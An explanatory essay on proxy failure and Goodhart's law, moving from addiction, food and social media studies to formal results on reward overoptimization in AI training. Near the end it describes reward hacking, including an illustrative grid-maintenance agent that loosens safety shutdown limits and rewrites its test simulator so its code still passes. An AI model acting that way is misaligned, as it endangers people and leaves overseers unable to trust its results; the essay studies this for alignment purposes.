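In 2013 Berridge and Mike Robinson showed that an animal can start to want something it has never enjoyed. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, intensely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting.

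The evidence in people is less direct. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, many of whom took drugs that mimic dopamine. About 17 per cent of those on the drugs had a problem with compulsive gambling, buying, sex or binge eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But doctors often see these compulsions ease when they reduce the dose. If a drug makes someone buy more, her extra purchases are poor evidence that the goods have become more enjoyable or useful to her.

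On most days, most people probably want roughly what they like. Wanting and liking are more likely to differ when something acts directly on the dopamine system, as addictive drugs do.

### Addiction as a proxy failure in the brain

John and colleagues describe addiction with the same framework of regulators, agents and proxies that they apply to the Hanoi rat bounty. The goal is the person's fitness or wellbeing. The regulator is the brain network that prioritizes possible actions. The agents are the brain's representations of those actions and of the things that prompt them, which compete for limited attention, time and energy. Dopamine is one of the proxies for value that help settle the competition.

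Dopamine normally serves as a proxy for value. An unexpectedly good meal triggers a burst of it, which strengthens the connections between neurons that represent whatever led to the meal, so the person becomes more likely to do it again. Many addictive drugs trigger or amplify this signal chemically, whether or not anything good has happened, and the connections that represent drug use grow stronger each time. Meanwhile, the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine, which pushes the person towards larger doses and makes food, friends and work seem less worthwhile.

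Natural selection could not have prepared people for every chemical that acts on dopamine. John and colleagues add that most people restrain such impulses day to day, with help from laws and social norms, and that childhood affects how vulnerable a person is. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, extends the argument to markets. He observes that many people see the mass production of highly addictive goods as a legitimate response to consumers' choices, and argues that they mistake a vulnerability in the brain's reward system for a preference.

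Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy defended the opposite view in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model a person knows that a drug is addictive and harmful, and plans her consumption over her whole life with this in mind. A simple version has her choose consumption $c_t$ in each period $t$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \delta^t u(c_t, S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = (1-d)S_t + c_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the accumulated stock of past consumption, $d$ is the rate at which it wears off and $\delta$ is the weight she gives to the future. A larger stock makes her worse off, which represents tolerance and ill health. It also makes the next dose more valuable to her, which represents craving. She may start using the drug after a divorce or a death in the family, and she may be miserable for years. Becker and Murphy's point is that she would be more miserable still if someone prevented her from using it.

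John and colleagues describe Becker and Murphy as defining an addict's drug use as a reflection of her preferences, which rules out proxy failure by assumption. That is a fair objection to inferring from drug use alone that it must be in the user's interest. But the model also makes testable predictions. If smokers plan ahead, they should cut down as soon as they learn of a future tax rise, and a lasting price rise should affect them more as the years go by. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found the second pattern in American cigarette sales, estimating that a permanent 10 per cent price increase reduced consumption by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run.

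Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found in 2001 that smokers respond to tax rises that legislators have announced but not yet imposed. They also showed that smokers who look ahead but lack self-control would respond in the same way, so this kind of evidence can't show whether smokers have self-control. The harm that addicts suffer can't show this either, because addicts could suffer it with or without self-control.

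A better test is whether the preference for the drug is stable. Ainslie (2024) argues in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* that an addiction differs from an ordinary goal only if the preference for it is temporary. A smoker who wants to smoke before, during and after a cigarette is hard to distinguish from someone with an unusual but settled taste. But if she resolves every morning to stop and smokes every evening, she has two conflicting preferences. She might then pay to restrict her future choices, whereas Becker and Murphy's planner would have no reason to, because the planner expects to follow the plan anyway.

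Some smokers will risk their own money to help themselves quit. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose whole balance would go to charity if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer opened an account. Those who received the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group, and the effect was still present in a surprise test after a year.

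A cigarette tax should make a rational smoker worse off, but it may help someone who wants to smoke less and can't. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that in both the United States and Canada, people who were likely to smoke reported being happier after cigarette taxes rose. Other differences between places that raised taxes and places that didn't could explain some of this.

The evidence seems to support Becker and Murphy's model only in part. Addicts respond to prices and incentives more than they would if they were helplessly compelled, as the model predicts, but the model has trouble explaining why some people pay to restrict their own future choices. It is also uncertain how many smokers are torn between smoking and quitting. Take-up in the Philippines was low, but some smokers may not recognise the conflict or may not trust themselves to pass the test.

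### Eating more without enjoying it more

Food is a less extreme case than drugs. Chang and Durante (2022), in *Why consumers have everything but happiness*, attribute much modern disease to a taste for sugar and fat that helped people when calories were scarce. Trials of ultra-processed food show more directly how changing the food people are offered affects how much they eat. The term usually refers to industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives.

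Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had 20 adults live in a research unit for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets had matching amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. The systematic review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that participants ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

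*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points out that participants rated the ultra-processed meals as just as pleasant and filling as the other meals. A simpler explanation than wanting without liking is that soft food with many calories in each mouthful is quick to eat, so a person can eat more of it before she feels full.

Later trials found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, Dicken and colleagues (2025) delivered food to 55 overweight adults in England, who followed a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets met national healthy-eating guidelines. Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.14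 to 1.87 percentage points, so the minimally processed diet's true advantage could be anything from trivial to substantial.

Reviewers disagree about what these trials show. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) concludes that, despite their small samples, they consistently show harmful short-term effects. In *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) conclude nearly the opposite. They note that the daily intake of Hall's participants fell by about 25 kilocalories with each day on the ultra-processed diet, and calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. The two diets also differed in texture, added sugar and source of fibre, so processing itself may not have been the cause. In the English trial, the difference in weight appeared only during the first diet participants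 followed, and participants found the minimally processed food less appealing.

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Extending a two-week trend by another two weeks is guesswork, and Dicken's participants still differed after eight weeks, at least on their first diet. The criticism about texture and ingredients matters for deciding which foods to avoid, but it matters less for whether consumption tracks wellbeing. Hall's participants ate more and gained weight without reporting more pleasure, whichever feature of the food was responsible.

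Rutigliani and colleagues also point out that Hall's participants did not shop, pay for food or see advertising. The trial therefore concerns eating rather than buying. A shopper who knows she overeats a food can choose not to buy it, and a shopper short of time or money may have good reasons to buy it.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

People spend time rather than money on Facebook, and economists can measure how much they value it by asking what payment they would accept to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61 per cent would do it for less than $102. The researchers then paid a random subset of this group to deactivate.

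People paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. Their score on an index of wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the Facebook app about a fifth less than the comparison group.

By the standard measure, users put a high value on something that slightly lowered their reported wellbeing. Both findings can be true if people use Facebook for reasons other than feeling good, such as keeping up with events. The experiment excluded the users who valued Facebook most. Participants also knew whether they had left Facebook, which could have influenced their answers.

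Allcott and a larger team reported a much bigger experiment in 2025, using data from before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect is in the same direction as the earlier result, but its size gives little support to claims that these platforms make the typical adult user miserable. The benefit of leaving may also have been unusually large because the election campaign was tense.

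*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, studied self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some of them to use social media and similar apps less for three weeks, and those people continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped. This fits Becker and Murphy's idea that past consumption makes present consumption more attractive. Others received a tool for limiting their own future use and cut their use by about 16 per cent without being paid to, which is hard to explain if people were already using their phones only as much as they wanted. From a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, though that figure depends more on the model's assumptions than the 16 per cent does.

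### Products people use but would rather did not exist

The existence of a product can make people worse off even if they have perfect self-control and know exactly what they are getting. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. It arises when a product makes life worse for people who don't use it.

A hypothetical student values a campus without TikTok at $0. When everyone else is on TikTok, using it is worth −$10 to her because she finds it a waste of time, and staying off it is worth −$50 because she misses the jokes and the invitations. She therefore uses TikTok and would demand $40 to give it up on her own, but she would pay $10 for it to disappear.

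Let $u(1,X)$ be a person's utility from using a free product when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ her utility from not using it. The standard measure of her benefit is $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$, or $40 in the example. The product's existence changes her utility by $u(1,X) - u(0,0)$, or −$10. The two amounts are equal only if other people's use does not affect those who abstain.

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both in 2023 with American college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then repeated the question, telling students to assume that the researchers had invited all participating students at the university to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to deactivate together. Students had a reason to answer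 honestly because the researchers told them that a computer would draw an offer at random and that their answers could determine what happened to them. The main sample had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others have an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
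| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The valuation changes sign when everyone leaves together. The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, and the average value of the product's existence remained clearly positive. That makes it less likely that students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or that the procedure pushed everyone towards negative answers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add in their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for continuing to use a platform they wished were gone.

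The TikTok result is stronger than the Instagram one. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent were willing to pay for everyone on campus to leave the platform, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users, whose average amount was small. The students answered differently when asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users. Part of the gap for TikTok may arise because the payment was for a month without it on one campus, while the direct question was about a world without it.

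Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached for the deactivation study agreed to take part. Those who refused probably value the platforms more, though 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Participants may have doubted that a campus-wide deactivation would happen. On average they put the chance at about 45 per cent for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations. The researchers therefore believe that their estimates understate the problem among participants. They have no comparable data for older adults or children.

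Something similar may apply to goods that people buy for status. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* summarises a survey by the same team, in which 44 per cent of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands, as did 69 per cent of people who owned none. The questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so the answers are weaker evidence than the social media experiment.

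This kind of trap violates the condition that a sale must not harm third parties. Neither better information nor more willpower would free the student in the example, because using TikTok is already her best option given what everyone else does.

### Income and reported wellbeing

Extra money generally helps people, which suggests that what they buy usually makes them better off. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, but that their day-to-day emotional wellbeing stopped improving with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in more than 1.7 million reports that 33,391 employed Americans made on their phones about how they felt at the time.

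The two sides then analysed the data together, and in 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people. It levels off at around $100,000 only among roughly the least happy fifth, perhaps because money can't relieve heartbreak or clinical depression.

Happiness in these studies rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so doubling a small income is associated with about the same gain as doubling a large one. An extra $1,000 is therefore associated with a much bigger gain for a poor person than for a rich one. This is another reason not to assume that a dollar of spending represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone.

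Richer people may be happier for reasons other than their money, such as better health, or because cheerful people earn more. Lotteries and cash grants avoid this problem. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draws. Each additional $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign that the effect wore off. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

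Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each to spend within three months. The recipients became happier than a comparison group that received nothing, and the gains were about three times as large in the lower-income countries as in the richer ones. Since the recipients had to spend the money, this is fairly direct evidence that what people buy can make them happier. The participants volunteered through social media, so they may not have been typical.

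Gains in wellbeing from money don't always last. In a study by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They reported less stress and better mental health than a comparison group in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. This looks like the habituation in Rayo and Becker's model, although the Swedish winners' gains did not fade.

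How people spend their money also affects how they feel. Ashley Whillans and colleagues (2017) gave 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 on each of two weekends, to spend on something that saved them time one weekend and on a material good the other. Participants reported feeling better after the purchase that saved time. When the researchers asked a different group of 98 working adults how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2 per cent mentioned saving time.

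## How does optimisation turn an imperfect proxy into a conflict?

A proxy can differ from its target for a long time without doing harm. Conflict begins when the proxy can rise further only if something else people care about falls.

In an invented example, a person has 90 units of time and money. She divides them among her children ($c$), her friends ($l$) and engineered treats ($t$), such as snack bars that a manufacturer has made as tempting as it can. The shop's sales equal $t$. Her evolutionary fitness equals $c$, on the crude assumption that nothing else affects how many descendants she leaves. Her wellbeing is

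$$W = \sqrt{c} + 2\sqrt{l} + \sqrt{t}.$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of anything adds less than the one before. Friends count double.

| Children, friends, treats | Sales | Fitness | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 60, 5 | 5 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 15, 60, 15 | 15 | 15 | 23.2 |
| 9, 36, 45 | 45 | 9 | 21.7 |
| 0, 0, 90 | 90 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 90, 0, 0 | 0 | 90 | 9.5 |

She starts in the top row. A shopping assistant that gets her to move ten units from her children to treats triples the shop's sales and also makes her slightly better off. Only her fitness falls. (The formula counts her wellbeing and ignores how the children fare.)

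The second row gives her the highest wellbeing she can reach. One more unit would add about 0.13 to her wellbeing wherever she put it, so she gains nothing by moving units. If the assistant keeps raising sales, her wellbeing falls, slowly at first and then quickly. The last unit of treats adds 0.05 to her wellbeing, but taking that unit from her children lowers it by 1, and taking it from her friends lowers it by 2. Maximising fitness is just as bad for her, since giving everything to her children also leaves her wellbeing at 9.5.

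Sales and wellbeing therefore rise together over the first ten units and conflict afterwards. The conflict also depends on her having no spare units. If ten of her units had been going to waste, the assistant could have turned them into treats without making anyone worse off.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, or ways optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and its goal. They often occur together.

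Regressional effects come from noise. Suppose a shop stocks 200 kinds of bar and promotes last month's best seller. Customers probably want that bar more than most, but it probably also had some luck, such as a bulk order from a running club. Choosing the best seller selects for both. If luck varies as much as customers' wants do, and both follow a bell curve, we should expect a bar with sales 10 above average to be only 5 above average in how much people want it, though promoting it is still the best choice. Garrabrant, who first set out the four kinds in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, considers this one the most benign and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever a proxy is imperfect.

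Extremal effects arise when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which anyone observed the proxy working. Over the first ten units in the example, each extra unit of treats came with about 0.05 more wellbeing. An analyst who drew a straight line through those results would predict a wellbeing of about 27 at 90 units of treats, but the true figure is 9.5. The relationship did not change, but the analyst's model of it was too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. In other cases the relationship changes past some point. For instance, someone who has more bars than she can eat may keep buying them to resell, and her purchases then no longer indicate her appetite. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate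 because behaviour changes sharply.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* includes a geometric version, in which proxy and target are correlated across a scatter of points, but no point lies beyond a certain distance from the centre. When there are only a few points, the one with the highest proxy value will tend to do well on the target too. With an enormous number of points, the one chosen will lie at the very edge, where the proxy is as high as it can be and the target is only average. The boundary then determines which point is chosen, and the correlation no longer matters.

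Causal effects occur when someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target. A shop may notice that people who buy bars are unusually happy, because hikers are happy and also buy bars. Persuading office workers to buy bars raises sales but doesn't get them hiking. Adding a bar to every basket by default is a cruder case, since it changes the sales figure directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score long answers highly, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's test for a causal effect is whether it disappears when one only chooses among existing cases. The shop's problem passes this test, because picking out people who already buy bars will still find happy hikers.

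Adversarial effects require another agent with its own goals. Once manufacturers know that the shop promotes whatever sells, they can buy their own bars to push them up the rankings and put the most eye-catching packaging on their most profitable recipes. The shop will then fill up with high-margin bars, although the margin has nothing to do with what customers want. Hanoi's rat farmers similarly bred rats to collect the bounty. When the regulator's own incentive prompts agents to behave this way, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they describe as supposed history, about a bounty on cobras in colonial India.

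### Chains of proxies

Noise builds up along a chain of proxies. Suppose an online shop ranks products by predicted sales. Predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with actual sales, sales have the same correlation with how much customers want the products, and wants have it with how much the products add to wellbeing. If every quantity is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, and each link's error is independent of the others, the correlation between the two ends is

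$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512.$$

A product that is 3 standard deviations above average on predicted sales will, on average, be 2.4 above average on actual sales, 1.9 on wants and 1.5 on wellbeing. The wellbeing advantage is half the size of the predicted sales advantage, but still worthwhile.

The calculation depends heavily on the independence of the errors. Take a chain with only two links, from sales to wants and from wants to wellbeing, each with a correlation of 0.6. Independent errors would give an overall correlation of 0.36. Without independence, the lowest possible value is

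$$0.6 \times 0.6 - \sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.6^2)} = 0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28.$$

To see how this could happen, suppose that sales depend partly on wants and partly on pressure, by which the shop gets people to buy things they don't much want. If pressure lowers wellbeing by as much as it raises sales, then in standardised units

$$\text{sales} = 0.6\,\text{want} + 0.8\,\text{pressure},$$
$$\text{wellbeing} = 0.6\,\text{want} - 0.8\,\text{pressure}.$$

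Sales are now a fair guide to wants, and wants to wellbeing, but the best-selling products are on average worse than ordinary for their buyers. In the Gaussian case, products 3 standard deviations above average on sales are, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations below average on wellbeing.

Even when every link is strong, the overall correlation can be negative. Two equal links guarantee a positive overall correlation only if each has a correlation above about 0.71, and three links with correlations of 0.8 could still produce an overall correlation as low as −0.35. A shop that has checked every link separately therefore still has to measure whether its top-ranked products are good for people.

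### When a smaller gain becomes a loss

If the quantities are Gaussian and the errors are independent, the expected value of the target equals the proxy multiplied by their correlation, with target and proxy both measured in standard deviations from their means. As long as the correlation is positive, the expected target rises linearly with the proxy, so optimising harder always improves it, though by less than the proxy suggests.

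The result is worse when high scores on the proxy come at the target's expense. In the model with pressure, the errors themselves are harmful. In the example of the 90 units, treats eventually use up what the person would have given to her friends and children. In an intermediate case, optimising harder stops helping but does no damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a weak Goodhart's law, and uses "strong" for cases where over-optimising the measure is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme.

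Researchers have proved several results about when optimisation destroys value, and each relies on different assumptions.

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), generalises the example of the 90 units. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better for her. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. She gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot optimises that reward as far as possible.

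Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled yet. In the example, a reward for sales drives the attributes for children and friends to zero.

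They remark that this isn't surprising and need not be bad, since an attribute's floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem concerns unlimited losses. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete reward will eventually take the person below it if two conditions hold. First, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough.

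The requirement about floors matters a great deal. The person in the example can't give her friends less than nothing, so her loss is severe but limited, and her wellbeing never falls below 9.5. Whether real losses have a limit depends on the omitted attribute. Neglecting a hobby can do only limited damage, while a person's health can get bad enough to outweigh almost any gain elsewhere.

The damage may not appear early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

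The theorem describes the end point of complete optimisation, not when the conflict begins. The result doesn't depend on the robot's method, so a better algorithm with the same reward would only reach that end point sooner.

### Rare, enormous errors

Even a reward that leaves nothing out will contain errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study these in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. When developers train a language model on such a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and so maximise

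$$E[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs for which the reward is reliable.

Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting the trained model's KL divergence from the original model can fail if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The trained model could behave normally almost all the time but, rarely, produce an output with an enormous error. Say the original model has a one in a trillion chance of producing an output that the reward overrates by at least 10,000, and training raises this to one in a thousand. The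 average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because the model almost never behaves differently. If the errors instead followed a standard normal distribution, such an output would be so improbable under the original model that raising its chance to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 50,000.

When the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, there are models with arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL penalty that are no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but by "catastrophic" they mean a total lack of improvement, not necessarily harm. They show only that such models exist. Whether training would produce one depends on how the training is done.

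Their result for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. Relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if that value has no upper limit and is light-tailed, and the errors are independent of it. But independence is again essential, and it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one counterexample, errors occur only among outputs of middling quality, where they are large and as often negative as positive. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for the reward eventually gains no true value.

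Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models. One model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly bell-shaped, as did the other's rewards for strings of random words. One test on random strings was ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found none whose reward would outweigh its KL penalty. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed, at least in these two models. However, Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of quality, which would explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation of a reward model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

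### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much detail developers would need to include in an objective to avoid these problems. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. They assume that the developers fix the objective in advance, and that the agent knows its environment and chooses whatever scores best.

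Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. One knows nothing about the world or the objective, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The other is highly capable but pursues an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They define a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the values of these two outcomes.

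Let $\bar V$ be the average true value that results from optimising the best objective anyone could choose without information about what people want, and let $\bar\sigma$ be its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

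$$\frac{1}{p}\, D_{KL}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

bits of information about what people want. The divergence here compares two weighted coins, with the two numbers as their chances of landing heads. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

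The size of this bound depends on its inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and a $p$ of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical phone photograph. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Meeting the bound also wouldn't guarantee safety, because it is only a minimum.

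The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a slightly longer one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. They argue that the required information would probably still be enormous. They leave for future work the common case of a system that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning.

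In one illustration, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

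### Weaker incentives

People can rarely do without proxies, but they can attach less reward to them. The economist George Baker worked out how strong an incentive should be when the measure is distorted, and a simple version of his model shows the reasoning.

A salesperson divides her effort between helping customers find bars they will enjoy and pressing bars on people who don't want them. Each unit of either activity adds one sale, but only helping adds a unit of real value. An amount of effort $x$ in one activity costs her $x^2/2$. If the shop pays her $b$ per sale, she puts $b$ units of effort into each activity. The real value is then $b$ and her total cost is $b^2$, which leaves a net gain of

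$$b - b^2.$$

With a full-strength commission ($b = 1$), the effort wasted on pressure cancels the whole benefit. The best rate is one half, which yields a net gain of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if the shop could pay for real value directly. Halving the commission therefore reduces the damage, but it also halves the effort that goes into helping. If each unit of pressure did customers as much harm as a unit of help did them good, the best commission would be zero. In a related result from 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that when an important part of a job can't be measured, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus for the parts that can.

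Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such contracts to the rewards that developers give AI systems. But the remedy doesn't carry over directly. The salesperson cuts back because effort is a burden to her, whereas a program that only maximises its reward will make the same choice if someone halves every reward value. Weakening the reward changes the result only when training weighs the reward against something else, such as the KL penalty.

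### Limits on optimisation

Developers can also stop optimising before further gains in the proxy start to reduce the target. In the example with the 90 units, the ideal limit is 15 units of treats. At 45 units the person is already worse off than when she started. Developers can't tell from sales figures alone that she has passed the best point, so someone has to measure wellbeing, at least occasionally, to know where to stop.

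Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing only that much that does better than acting in ignorance when optimised to some limited degree. This holds as long as some ordinary ways of acting are better than others. The theorem does not show how to find the right degree, and a limit that prevents disaster also rules out some of the best outcomes.

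The form of the limit also matters. A KL penalty allows a rare output to become a billion times more common if it remains rare overall, which is why it can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Quantilization is stricter. The system picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its ordinary options as ranked by the proxy, so no output can become more than ten times as likely as before. However, it will usually miss the best option, and its safety depends on the ordinary behaviour it draws from.

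Capping the reward also removes the incentive to chase enormous errors. But real payoffs can be heavy-tailed too, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A trading program with a capped reward would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider restricting what the robot may change. If it has to leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged, a suitable reward can rise only when the person's utility rises. But in the example, all 90 units are in use, so an assistant that may not touch the time and money for children and friends can't sell another bar, and the person misses the improvement from 22.7 to 23.2.

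Combining this restriction with a reward that people keep updating gives better results. At each step, the person rewards two attributes, the one where an extra unit would benefit her most and the one where it would benefit her least, and holds everything else fixed. At the start of the example, these are treats and children. The assistant shifts units between them until she has 15 of each, which is the best possible allocation. This works only if she knows how much each attribute currently matters to her. The assistant must also move slowly enough for her to react, and must not interfere when she changes the reward.

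### Several proxies at once

Adding proxies helps most against noise. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.73. Averaging four such measures raises it to about 0.83. If all four share the same error, they are no better than one. A shop that combines sales, clicks and time on the page may have this problem, because all three may reflect how tempted customers are.

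More proxies can also cover more of what matters. If the assistant's reward included what the person gets from friends as well as treats, $2\sqrt{l} + \sqrt{t}$, the assistant would steer her towards 72 units for friends and 18 for treats. Her wellbeing would be 21.2, far better than 9.5 but below where she started. Her children would get nothing, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes implies. Each added proxy also needs a weight, and a wrong weight adds error.

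*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests using a second proxy only as a check. The shop would choose products by sales, then ask a sample of buyers a month later whether they were glad they bought them. As long as the shop doesn't use the survey to choose products, and the survey's errors are independent of those in sales, it gives a fair estimate of how good the chosen products are. Researchers do the same when they hold back data to test a trained model. Once the shop starts choosing products by their survey results, it also selects for errors in the survey, and the check loses its value.

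Garrabrant also suggests keeping a proxy secret from anyone who might game it. This may work on employees, though he doubts it would work on a far more capable adversary. Secrecy also handicaps honest agents, who can't aim at a standard they don't know.

### Selection on whoever sets the proxy

The remaining remedy is the pressure behind a proxy cascade, which drives out regulators with badly chosen proxies, so nobody has to work out the right proxy in advance. If the person in the example stays only with shops that leave her at least as well off as she was at the start, a shop that sells her 45 units of treats will lose her, while one that stops at 15 will keep her.

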